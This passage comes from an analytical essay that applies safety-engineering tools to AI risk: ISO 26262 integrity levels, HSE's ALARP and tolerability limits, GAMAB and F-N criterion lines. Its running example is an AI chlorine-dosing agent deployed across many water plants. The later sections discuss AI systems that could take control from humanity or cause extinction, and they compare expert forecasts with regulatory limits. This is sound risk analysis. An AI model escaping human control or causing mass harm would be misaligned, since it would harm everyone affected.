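By the same rule, a part that goes into ten million cars needs no higher level than one that goes into a hundred. This is reasonable for random hardware faults. Suppose a million cars each run for 9,500 hours, a typical lifetime, and just meet the ASIL D target. About 95 of them will have a dangerous hardware failure. These failures matter, but they happen one at a time, in different places and over many years. A larger fleet does not raise any one owner's risk, and the manufacturer has a chance to spot a pattern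 and recall the cars.

For the dosing agent, this reasoning fails in two places. First, a random fault hurts someone only if it coincides with a dangerous situation. If the fault occurs 10⁻⁸ times an hour and the situation takes up 1% of the time, the two coincide about 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. With a trained model, the situation may itself cause the failure. Suppose the agent always misjudges the dose when it receives one unusual combination of sensor readings, which occurs at a given plant once in ten years. Exposure is E1, so the total is 7 and the agent needs only ASIL A. Second, that exposure rating covers a single plant. Across 1,000 plants, the combination occurs about twice a week, so exposure for the whole fleet would be at least E3 and the required level at least ASIL C.

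Counting the whole fleet would correct the frequency estimate, but it would not account for failures that happen at the same time. A storm could wash the same sediment into hundreds of rivers in one afternoon, or an update could change the sensor data format at every plant overnight. The same mistake would then occur at many plants before anyone had learned from the first one.

Cars also share software, and ISO 26262 relies on strict development methods to keep shared mistakes out. Cars also tend to meet rare situations at different times, which gives engineers time to react. If its agents failed one at a time, a water company could react even faster, by switching off all 1,000 within minutes of the first bad dose. Excluding fleet size is therefore tolerable if the development methods remove most shared mistakes and the remaining ones show up one at a time. For a trained model, the first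 condition is doubtful, as the previous section explained, and the second depends on what the plants have in common.

### Adapting the standard

ISO has already adapted the scheme once, for motorcycles, which have their own levels that map onto the ASILs. ISO (2022) lists 123 differences between the two schemes, 72 of them in hazard analysis. Some of the differences reflect how motorcycles move and how much depends on the rider. But ISO also says that the established level of technology in the motorcycle industry makes ASILs inappropriate, and under the mapping no motorcycle hazard reaches ASIL D. The requirements therefore depend partly on what the industry can do. If AI developers asked for their own levels on the same grounds, the levels would be easier to meet but would no longer show how much risk people should accept.

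Researchers have tried for years to fit machine learning into ISO 26262. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) mentions two early lines of work. Salay and colleagues analysed the gaps between the standard and what machine learning needs over its life cycle, and Cheng and colleagues expressed the standard's requirements quantitatively for machine-learned functions.

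In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without any fault. Much of the added material covers issues that barely exist for ordinary software, such as how to specify and check a training dataset, and how to handle retraining and renewed approval once a system is on the road.

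Retraining matters because developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further for one task. Ullrich and colleagues argue that this changes the weights and makes all earlier proofs and validation obsolete. That may be too strict, since tests of the original model are still some evidence about the fine-tuned one. But a water company could not rely on those tests alone if its supplier had fine-tuned the agent for chlorine dosing.

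ISO/PAS 8800 has no table of methods for each level. ISO concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to set detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle. This is more honest than listing methods that nobody has shown to work, but it loses much of what made integrity levels attractive, because two companies with the same ASIL could present quite different arguments. The document doesn't cover hazard analysis, so a team with an AI component still rates severity, exposure and controllability by the 2018 rules, and still leaves out fleet size.

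## Tolerable risk and the ALARP principle

IEC 61508 relies on a tolerable accident frequency but does not set one, and ISO 26262 does not use one. Someone still has to decide how much risk of death people should tolerate. Britain has publicly debated this for decades, so it is a good place to test the first premise, that people can agree on a tolerable frequency of harm.

### Three regions of risk

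Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Experts had mostly settled such matters among themselves, and some doubted that ordinary people could understand the figures or wanted to see them. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applied the same approach to workplace hazards in general. HSE still relies on it and says the principles have not changed.

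The approach divides risks into three regions, with these limits on one person's chance of death per year:

| Region | Workers | Public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | The operator reduces the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
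| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

A tolerable risk is one that people live with in return for some benefit, while expecting somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. This is different from an acceptable risk. For comparison, lightning kills about 1 person in 10 million each year, and hardly anyone changes their plans because of it.

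The regions rest on different moral ideas. HSE bases the upper limit on equity, meaning that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much other people would benefit from denying it. Below the limit, the reasoning is mostly about costs and benefits.

In practice the limits rarely matter. In 1999/2000, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in British farming, forestry and related work, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines and admits that public concern often counts for more. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historic risk of death was low.

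### Gross disproportion

The test for the middle region comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway gave way. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine, and it lost. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it bears the burden of proving so. A precaution is therefore compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

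Nobody has defined "grossly disproportionate". HSE has no formula and judges each case separately, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb. Under these, the costs of a safety measure are grossly disproportionate if they are more than 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public, or 10 times for high risks to the public.

Suppose that 200 people work at a plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new safeguard would reduce this to 1 in 100,000 for the 20 years the plant has left. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

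(10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × 200 × 20 = 0.36

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. Preventing 0.36 deaths is therefore worth about £815,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must install the safeguard unless it costs more than about £2.4 million. Discounting future benefits at 1.5% a year, as HSE allows, lowers that to about £2.1 million. If the 200 people were neighbours instead of workers, their risk would already be at the limit for the public, and a factor of 10 would raise the required spending to about £8 million.

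The £2,264,000 is a value for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not a price for anyone's life. None of those people knows whether they would have been the one to die.

Cost-benefit analysis justifies surprisingly little spending to prevent rare disasters. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts expect one such explosion in 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. Even if the company must spend up to 10 times the benefit, the limit is only about £93,000. If the true frequency were one in 1,000 years, the limit would be £9.3 million. The result depends almost entirely on the estimated frequency, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

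HSE therefore does not let companies use these sums to justify a risk in the unacceptable region, or to argue against established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. The test still leaves plenty of room for judgement. More than half a century after the Edwards case, a review by Britain's rail regulator, ORR, found that the industry tested reasonable practicability inconsistently.

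### Why industries tolerate different risks

An AI developer looking for a number to copy would find a wide choice:

| Setting | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Each type of catastrophic system failure |
| British nuclear power, public | 1 in 10,000 per year | One person's death |
| British nuclear power, workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | One worker's death |
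| NASA's commercial crew flights | 1 in 270 per 210-day mission | Loss of the crew |

The gap looks wider than it is because the units differ. Aviation regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 types of catastrophic system failure, so the total allowance is one in 10 million per hour. A passenger who flies 50 hours a year would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 200,000 from these failures if each type just met its limit. An astronaut's risk on a single mission is still about 700 times higher.

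Consent explains part of this. Astronauts volunteer, and they know the odds better than almost anyone. People who live near a nuclear station mostly did not choose the risk, and HSE's limit for them is ten times stricter than for the workers inside, who are paid. The type of death matters too. The 1988 document mentions a suggestion that people more readily tolerate the risk of sudden electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year, than an insidious danger like poisoning.

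Each number partly reflects what an industry could manage when the number was set. When regulators chose the aviation figure, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave one in 10 million for all system failures, which the regulators then divided by 100 to get one in a billion. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, so 1 in 270 was a fourfold improvement. HSE says that its upper limits were derived for the activities that are hardest to control.

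Copying "one in a billion" from aviation would give AI a target that looks strict but lacks the accident record that made it reasonable in aviation. For the fleet of water plants, HSE's limit for the public is the closest match, because residents cannot easily choose another water supplier, would not notice the danger, and fear being poisoned.

### At least as good as before

French railways use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. To apply it, engineers need a reference system and a record of its accidents, but they don't need to put a monetary value on preventing a death.

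Suppose the 1,000 plants had one dangerous overdose between them in the 20 years before they adopted the dosing agent, or one per 20,000 plant-years. The agent makes 36,500 changes a year at each plant, so it would match that record if one change in 730 million were dangerous. This limit is about twice as strict as the one the first section derived from the oil and gas industry, and setting it doesn't require putting a value on a life.

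GAMAB is less demanding than ALARP in one respect, because the company can stop reducing risk once the agent is as safe as the old arrangement, even if a cheap limiter would make it ten times safer. The word "overall" also allows trade-offs. An agent that prevented many small dosing errors could pass while introducing a rare fault that affects hundreds of plants on the same day. The rule also requires a reference system. The old way of dosing chlorine is an obvious one, but a general-purpose model that writes software, advises patients and runs laboratory equipment has no single predecessor.

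### ALARP for the dosing agent

To apply ALARP, the water company has to know what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. To show that the remaining risk is tolerable at all, the company also has to say what the people exposed to that risk get in return.

The company can get a supplier's quote for 1,000 limiters and estimate the cost of maintenance, training and lost output. AI developers would find HSE's rules on which costs count restrictive. A company may count production it loses permanently, but if it sells the product later, it may count only the interest lost through the delay. By analogy, a developer that delays a model for three months of safety testing could count three months' revenue as a cost only if it had lost the customers permanently. It also could not count costs to other people, such as patients who wait longer for an AI-designed drug, because HSE treats these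 wider effects as a matter for government, not for the company that creates the risk.

The benefit to residents is harder to state. HSE lists maintaining water supplies among the benefits for which people tolerate risk, but these residents already had water. The agent perhaps adds steadier dosing and a lower bill, and the company could measure both in a trial.

The missing number is the amount of risk removed. Suppose that each dangerous change kills five people on average unless a limiter stops it, and that the limiter stops nearly all of them. If one change in a million is dangerous, a limiter prevents about 0.18 deaths a year at each plant, a benefit worth about £413,000. If the true rate is one in a billion, the benefit is £413. With a disproportion factor of 10, a limiter that costs £5,000 a year is clearly compulsory in the first case but not in the second, where the ceiling is about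 £4,100. To tell which case it was in, the company would need to know the agent's failure rate, which, according to the third premise, developers can demonstrate.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows how a missing software failure rate can also lead analysts to spend money on improving the wrong component. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third component can cause an accident on its own. The mechanical part fails 1 time in 100 and the third component 1 time in 100,000. Analysts who assume that the program practically never fails will spend money on the third component. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, the program and mechanical part fail together 1 time in 10,000, making them ten times as likely to cause an accident as the third component.

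HSE, however, normally starts from good practice rather than calculations, and expects companies to follow it regardless of their risk estimates. This approach would suit AI well if there were any settled practice to follow, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a field that lacks stable scientific consensus, and HSE is still developing its approach to AI.

When a hazard's likelihood is very uncertain, HSE puts more weight on the consequences and, at the extreme, assumes that the event will happen. It also warns against treating an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. On that basis, the water company would have to assume that the agent will sooner or later make a dangerous change, and fit the limiters without waiting for a failure rate. That seems the right decision, and ALARP can lead to it even if the third premise fails.

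Like the exposure ratings in ISO 26262, HSE's individual limits do not account for the size of the fleet. Suppose each plant serves 50,000 people. If one change in a million is dangerous and kills five residents, a resident's yearly risk is about 1 in 274,000, well inside the tolerable region. Across the fleet, the agent would kill about 180 people a year. HSE recognises that the total risk can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is small, and it has separate criteria for accidents that kill many people at once.

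### When the possible harm is extinction

Some researchers worry that a sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Feakins and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for ordinary risk assessment, because the severity of such a catastrophe appears to be infinite and no probability is small enough to compensate. They argue that ALARP eases the problem by letting a developer go ahead once the measures needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

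The reply does not work if the severity really is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite loss is worth an infinite amount, so no safeguard could be too expensive, and under ALARP the developer could never stop adding them.

At £2,264,000 per death, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at about £18 quadrillion. A safeguard that removed a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then be worth £18 million, or £180 million with a disproportion factor of 10. A large AI company could spend either sum. This valuation excludes everyone who would never be born, and HSE concedes that there is no agreed weighting for harm to future generations. But if one accepts some finite value, Feakins and colleagues are right that ALARP gives a developer a point at which it can stop adding safeguards.

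That only helps if the risk starts in the tolerable region. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. So if an AI system has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, each person's risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times HSE's limit for the public, even without treating extinction as infinitely bad or counting future generations.

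HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, states that an operator cannot demonstrate ALARP in the unacceptable region and that gross disproportion does not apply there. The operator has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. The 2001 framework, which is still in force, has the same structure. A developer who believed the 1% estimate could therefore not defend a launch by showing that more safety work would be too expensive. It would first have to reduce the risk at least tenfold.

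Reducing the risk of extinction to below 1 in 10,000 a year might not be enough. At that level, the expected number of deaths is still 800,000 a year, which no regulator would accept. HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. If extinction is one of those risks, no probability is low enough for ALARP to apply.

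Developers who think the chance of extinction is far smaller would dispute the starting estimate, and they may be right. But there are no failure data from which to estimate that chance. When a likelihood is very uncertain, HSE's fallback is to concentrate on the consequences, and that approach would not favour these developers.

Developers might instead argue that they qualify for the exception HSE allows in exceptional circumstances, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system. HSE illustrates this flexibility with an emergency crew that briefly enters intolerable danger to save lives. That exposes a few trained people for a short time, whereas a developer relying on the exception would expose eight billion people without asking them.

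## Societal risk and F-N curves applied to AI catastrophe

A limit on one person's chance of death does not reflect how many people share the risk, so regulators also consider the total effect on society, especially from accidents that kill many people at once. Engineers call this societal risk.

### Drawing an F-N curve

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose one large water-treatment plant stores chlorine gas, and engineers have estimated four possible accidents there:

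| Accident | Deaths | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of accidents with at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leak in the store room | 1 | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 164 years |
| Overdose reaches a few streets | 5 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 900 years |
| Overdose reaches the whole town | 60 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 9,100 years |
| Gas tank bursts | 300 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |

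The last column gives the curve. The engineers fill it in by adding up the frequencies from the bottom row, which lists the worst accident. For example, accidents with at least 60 deaths happen 1/10,000 + 1/100,000 = 0.00011 times a year. The curve looks like a staircase. It is level from 6 to 60 deaths because every accident on this list that kills at least 6 people kills at least 60. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

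Analysts can also draw the curve from real accidents. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses British accidents from 1967 to 2001 to compare railways with road and air transport.

### Criterion lines

A criterion line is a limit on the same chart:

F ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ

*C* is the tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as deaths increase. On a logarithmic chart, the limit is a straight line with slope −*a*.

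With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills a single person, so one accident with 100 deaths counts the same as 100 accidents with one death each. With a slope of −2, the accident that kills 100 people must be 10,000 times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the shallower line risk neutral and the steeper one risk averse, and attributes the aversion to the public's reaction to large accidents. An explosion that kills 1,000 people may disturb a country more than 1,000 separate road deaths.

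### Limits in three countries

Britain's published limit is a single point on an F-N graph. HSE regards the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency at one major industrial activity is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, made during a dispute over industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the surrounding population, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

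Turning the point into a line requires choosing a slope. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites assumed −1, which makes C = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01. It also stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

The Netherlands uses C = 0.001 and a slope of −2 for each industrial facility. Dutch authorities must justify a risk whether it is above or below the line. A statistical argument supports the slope. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the country's average yearly deaths plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the toll varies, and for a rare accident that kills N people with yearly probability p, it is about N√p. Keeping it below a fixed number requires p to fall with the square of N.

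The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm. Under the Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the case for action grows once a dam's yearly chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000. If a failure would kill between 10 and 1,000 people, the threshold falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, which is a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. Above 1,000 deaths it stays at 1 in a million, because the Bureau doesn't want to divert money to very safe dams from dams that are much more likely to fail. The Bureau justifies the 1 in 10,000 threshold by pointing out that an average American's yearly chance of dying from any cause is 90 times higher.

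The Bureau plots each dam's chance of failure directly, without adding frequencies into a cumulative curve. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* contrasts this with the F-N charts that most other jurisdictions use. For a single type of accident the two give the same answer, so the three limits are easy to compare:

| Deaths | Britain, assuming slope −1 | Netherlands | Bureau of Reclamation |
|---|---|---|---|
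| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years | 1 in 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years | 1 in a million years |

The invented water plant meets the British line at every point. It exceeds the Dutch line everywhere, by a factor of 6 for accidents with at least one death and by a factor of 900 for the bursting tank. If it were judged as a dam, it would exceed the Bureau's guideline by a factor of 3 to 50, depending on the accident.

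These institutions offer mixed evidence for the premise that people can agree on a tolerable frequency of harm. Each settled on a number and has used it for years. But their numbers differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, and the Bureau explicitly makes no claim about how much risk society should accept.

### Extending the British limit to billions of deaths

AI forecasts mostly concern accidents far larger than any on these charts. Starting from HSE's point at 50 deaths, a slope of −1 gives F = 0.01/N and a slope of −2 gives F = 0.5/N²:

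| Deaths | Tolerable frequency, slope −1 | Tolerable frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million years | 1 in 200 million years |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million years | 1 in 2 trillion years |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 1 in 80 billion years | 1 in 1.3 quintillion years |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 800 billion years | 1 in 128 quintillion years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old, so figures like these should make anyone suspicious of the method.

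These figures come from extrapolating a judgement about one industrial area by a factor of 160 million. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. *F-N Curves for Public Safety Risks Associated with Dam Failures* (McCann and Lundqvist, 2022) notes that historical data served as a benchmark for today's tolerable-risk guidelines, but no such data exist for accidents that kill a tenth of humanity.

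The choice of slope also matters far more at this scale. The two lines meet at 50 deaths, but at eight billion their tolerable frequencies differ by a factor of 160 million, and regulators have no experience that shows which is right.

No one could show that an activity met such a limit, either. An engineer who calculates a one in 800 billion chance of disaster may easily have a one in a million chance of having overlooked something important. Almost all the uncertainty is then about whether the calculation is right. This may be the best argument for a floor like the Bureau's one in a million, although the Bureau chose its floor with dams in mind and for budgetary reasons.

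### What forecasters and company leaders estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. One question was how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

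The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median forecasts of four leading models on a similar question. On 10 September 2026, these were a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The paper compares this with the experts' overall estimate of 2% by 2050, which doesn't assume any particular speed of progress.

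People inside AI companies have given higher figures. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%.

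The criterion lines use yearly frequencies, so these cumulative probabilities need converting. If the chance of an event within T years is P, and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The experts' estimate of 2% by the end of 2050 covers about 24.5 years, which works out to 0.08% a year. The table converts the other estimates the same way and shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each lies above the extended British lines.

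| Who | Event | Stated chance | Average per year | Orders of magnitude above slope −1 | Orders of magnitude above slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | AI-caused catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 2% by 2050 | 0.08% | 8 | 15 |
| AI models | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of people die | 0.01% in 12 months | 0.01% | 7 | 14 |
| AI models | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of people die | 6% by 2050 | 0.25% | 8 | 16 |
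| Anthropic's head of alignment science | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in a decade | Over 1% | 10 | 18 |
| Amodei | Human extinction | 25% in a few decades, taken here as 30 years | 1% | 10 | 18 |

The assumption of a steady yearly risk is wrong. The AI models' average up to 2050 is 25 times their figure for the next 12 months, which puts most of the danger later. This error hardly affects the comparison, because even the lowest figure in the table is eight million times the more lenient limit.

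The gap is much smaller for smaller accidents. The experts also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The experts' figure comes to about 4% a year, or 200 times HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths. But HSE's limit applies to one site, while the forecast covers the whole world. For accidents of this size, the experts' forecast is about equal to the combined risk from 200 chemical sites that each just meet the limit, which would together produce one such accident every 25 years on average.

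The forecast probabilities fall much more slowly than the death toll rises. Between 50 deaths and 800 million, the toll grows 16-million-fold, but the experts' estimate of the yearly probability drops only about 50-fold. An F-N curve through those two points would have a slope of roughly −0.2, which is nearly flat. The estimate for the 50-death threshold also includes events that cause huge damage without killing anyone, so the true curve is probably flatter still. On these numbers, the largest disasters account for almost all expected deaths from AI, and a regulator who concentrated on frequent, moderate accidents would miss most of the risk.

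Some published warnings about AI can't be plotted on an F-N curve. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. An F-N curve counts only deaths, but according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but that wording gives no number to plot.

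### Rogero's risk matrix and Compton's limit

Rogero, the former ExxonMobil engineer whose review MIRI published, compared AI with industrial practice using a simpler tool, the risk matrix. This is a grid with likelihood on one axis, usually in tenfold steps, and severity on the other. Coloured zones show what a company should do. In oil and gas, a company might tolerate an orange risk for a while as it prepares a fix, but shut down the plant over a red one.

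Rogero looked for the worst credible scenario, as he would have done at a refinery, and chose human extinction. He took its likelihood from the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. An ordinary risk matrix has no row or column for such an event, so he had to enlarge it. He concluded that a mature industry would stop work immediately.

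He cautions that the estimate covers a whole field rather than one project, isn't a yearly figure, and leaves out the benefits of AI. TU Delft also points out that a risk matrix usually treats events one at a time and ignores their combined effect, a weakness that an F-N curve avoids. This weakness matters little for extinction, where one event dominates everything else.

Rogero's other comparison is with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists worried that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. One of them, Arthur Compton, reportedly decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. The survey's 5% is about 17,000 times that limit. Rogero guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk from AI by one or two orders of magnitude, and a massive investment in alignment research by one more.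 Even a reduction of three orders of magnitude would only lower 5% to 0.005%, which is still about 17 times Compton's limit.

But Compton's limit of 3 in a million, taken as the risk for a single year, is 2.4 million times what the British line allows for eight billion deaths when extended at a slope of −1. He was weighing the danger against the chance that the Nazis would get the bomb first, and the physicists could calculate the answer from laws they understood well. His limit is useful mainly because somebody apparently meant to act on it when the possible harm was everyone's death. It is also one man's view, and the other people at risk had no say in it.

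### Are criterion lines consistent?

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two systems that each exactly meet the limit F = 1/N. One has a 10-death accident every 10 years, and the other has a 100-death accident every 100 years. Together they should exactly meet their combined limit of 2/N, but accidents with at least 10 deaths happen only 0.11 times a year, which is 55% of the 0.2 allowed. A company could therefore gain room for extra risk by treating two sites as one.

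A system can also go from failing to passing while its expected deaths rise, because only its worst point relative to the line counts. Against a line of slope −2 through HSE's point, the invented water plant fails only because of the bursting tank. If the company halved the frequency of that accident but let the five-death overdose become ten times as common, the plant would pass, even though its expected deaths would more than triple, from 0.019 to 0.0625 a year.

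A slope of −1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that a single accident has the same expected deaths wherever it falls on such a line. But a site whose curve follows the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths has about 7.5 times the expected deaths of a site with just one accident on the line, and both count as barely tolerable under this criterion.

Evans and Verlander would replace the F-N lines with a rule that minimises average harm. HSE moved in that direction, preferring expected deaths in its now-withdrawn guidance because research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents. This rule is better for choosing between two designs, but it doesn't bring AI risk any closer to a tolerable level. The experts' estimate of 0.08% a year, multiplied by 800 million deaths, gives about 660,000 expected deaths a year. A single accident on the British line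 with a slope of −1 contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year. The ratio is 66 million, the same eight orders of magnitude as before.

### One site or a whole industry

The AI forecasts cover every developer in the world, whereas the British and Dutch limits apply to one site and the American guideline to one dam. A fair comparison needs a limit for the whole AI industry.

The Dutch flood-defence committee started with a national limit and divided it among installations:

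C = (100β ÷ (k√Nₐ))²

Here Nₐ is the number of independent locations, k is the number of standard deviations and β is a factor for how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 locations, C is 0.001, which is the Dutch limit for chemical installations. If one installation received the whole national allowance, C would be 1, which is 1,000 times looser than the Dutch limit.

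Treating the AI industry as 1,000 chemical sites would therefore remove three of the eight orders of magnitude. Removing all eight would require treating it as about 66 million sites. HSE also counts a cross-country pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods as a single industrial activity, so a regulator could reasonably treat one AI model used at many plants as one activity.

An industry-wide limit on extinction risk would be stricter for each company. Extinction can happen only once, so all developers would have to share one allowance, and each would get only part of it.

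### Forecasts without accident records

Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific although no data support it, and Rogero concedes a similar point. Humanity has never built a superintelligent machine, so there are no past outcomes on which to base such a figure.

Safety engineers don't always have accident records either. The Bureau of Reclamation generally gets its probabilities from experts' judgement, since the dam being assessed has not failed. Its teams first describe how the dam could fail, perhaps by water seeping through cracked rock and carrying soil away until the crest collapses. They then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply these probabilities together. To estimate the number of deaths, they can draw on about 60 past cases.

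The AI forecasts are much less well supported. A single number for "AI-caused catastrophe" covers many possible sequences of events, most of which nobody has described in that detail. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which gives some reason to take automated forecasts seriously. But nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, and the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models had probably also seen some of the human estimates, so their answers are not fully independent evidence.

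Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes pricing the most severe AI risks the way the US government requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would force people to write down specific scenarios. However, it would mainly improve estimates of the damage, and the estimates of probability are weaker.

The Bureau notes that an estimate can be very uncertain and still support a confident decision if better information would be unlikely to move it across the limit. The experts' figure would have to be 66 million times too high for a corrected figure to fall to the extended British line with a slope of −1, but only about 800 times too high for it to fall to the Bureau's floor of one in a million. An 800-fold error is quite possible when there is no record to check against. The forecasts therefore settle the matter only for someone who accepts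 the extended line, which has little support at this scale, and leave it open for someone who prefers the floor.

### Extinction and benefits

On an F-N chart, extinction (eight billion deaths) is only ten times as large as an event that kills 800 million people. Many people think it would be far more than ten times as bad, because nobody would be left to recover and no later generations would be born. If they are right, the lines are too lenient and the gap is wider than the table shows.

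Extinction also undermines the idea of a tolerable frequency. Regulators have mostly improved safety rules by learning from disasters. The failure of Teton Dam in 1976 led to the Bureau's dam safety programme, and severe industrial accidents shaped Dutch policy. A limit of one accident in 5,000 years makes sense for a society that will investigate the accident and tighten the rules. Nobody would investigate an extinction. It can also happen only once, so "once in 800 billion years" can't describe its frequency and can only express how confident people should be that it won't happen at all.

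The remaining objection is that every comparison so far leaves out AI's potential benefits. The Dutch factor β provides a rough way to include them. The committee's scale runs from 0.01, for a factory whose neighbours neither chose it nor benefit from it, to 100, for mountain climbing. Because C depends on the square of β, moving from the chemical industry's 0.03 to mountain climbing's 100 would loosen the Dutch limit by seven orders of magnitude. The experts' estimate exceeds the original limit by nearly 18 orders of magnitude, so it would still exceed the loosened limit by about 11, even if everyone accepted the risk from AI as willingly as climbers accept theirs.

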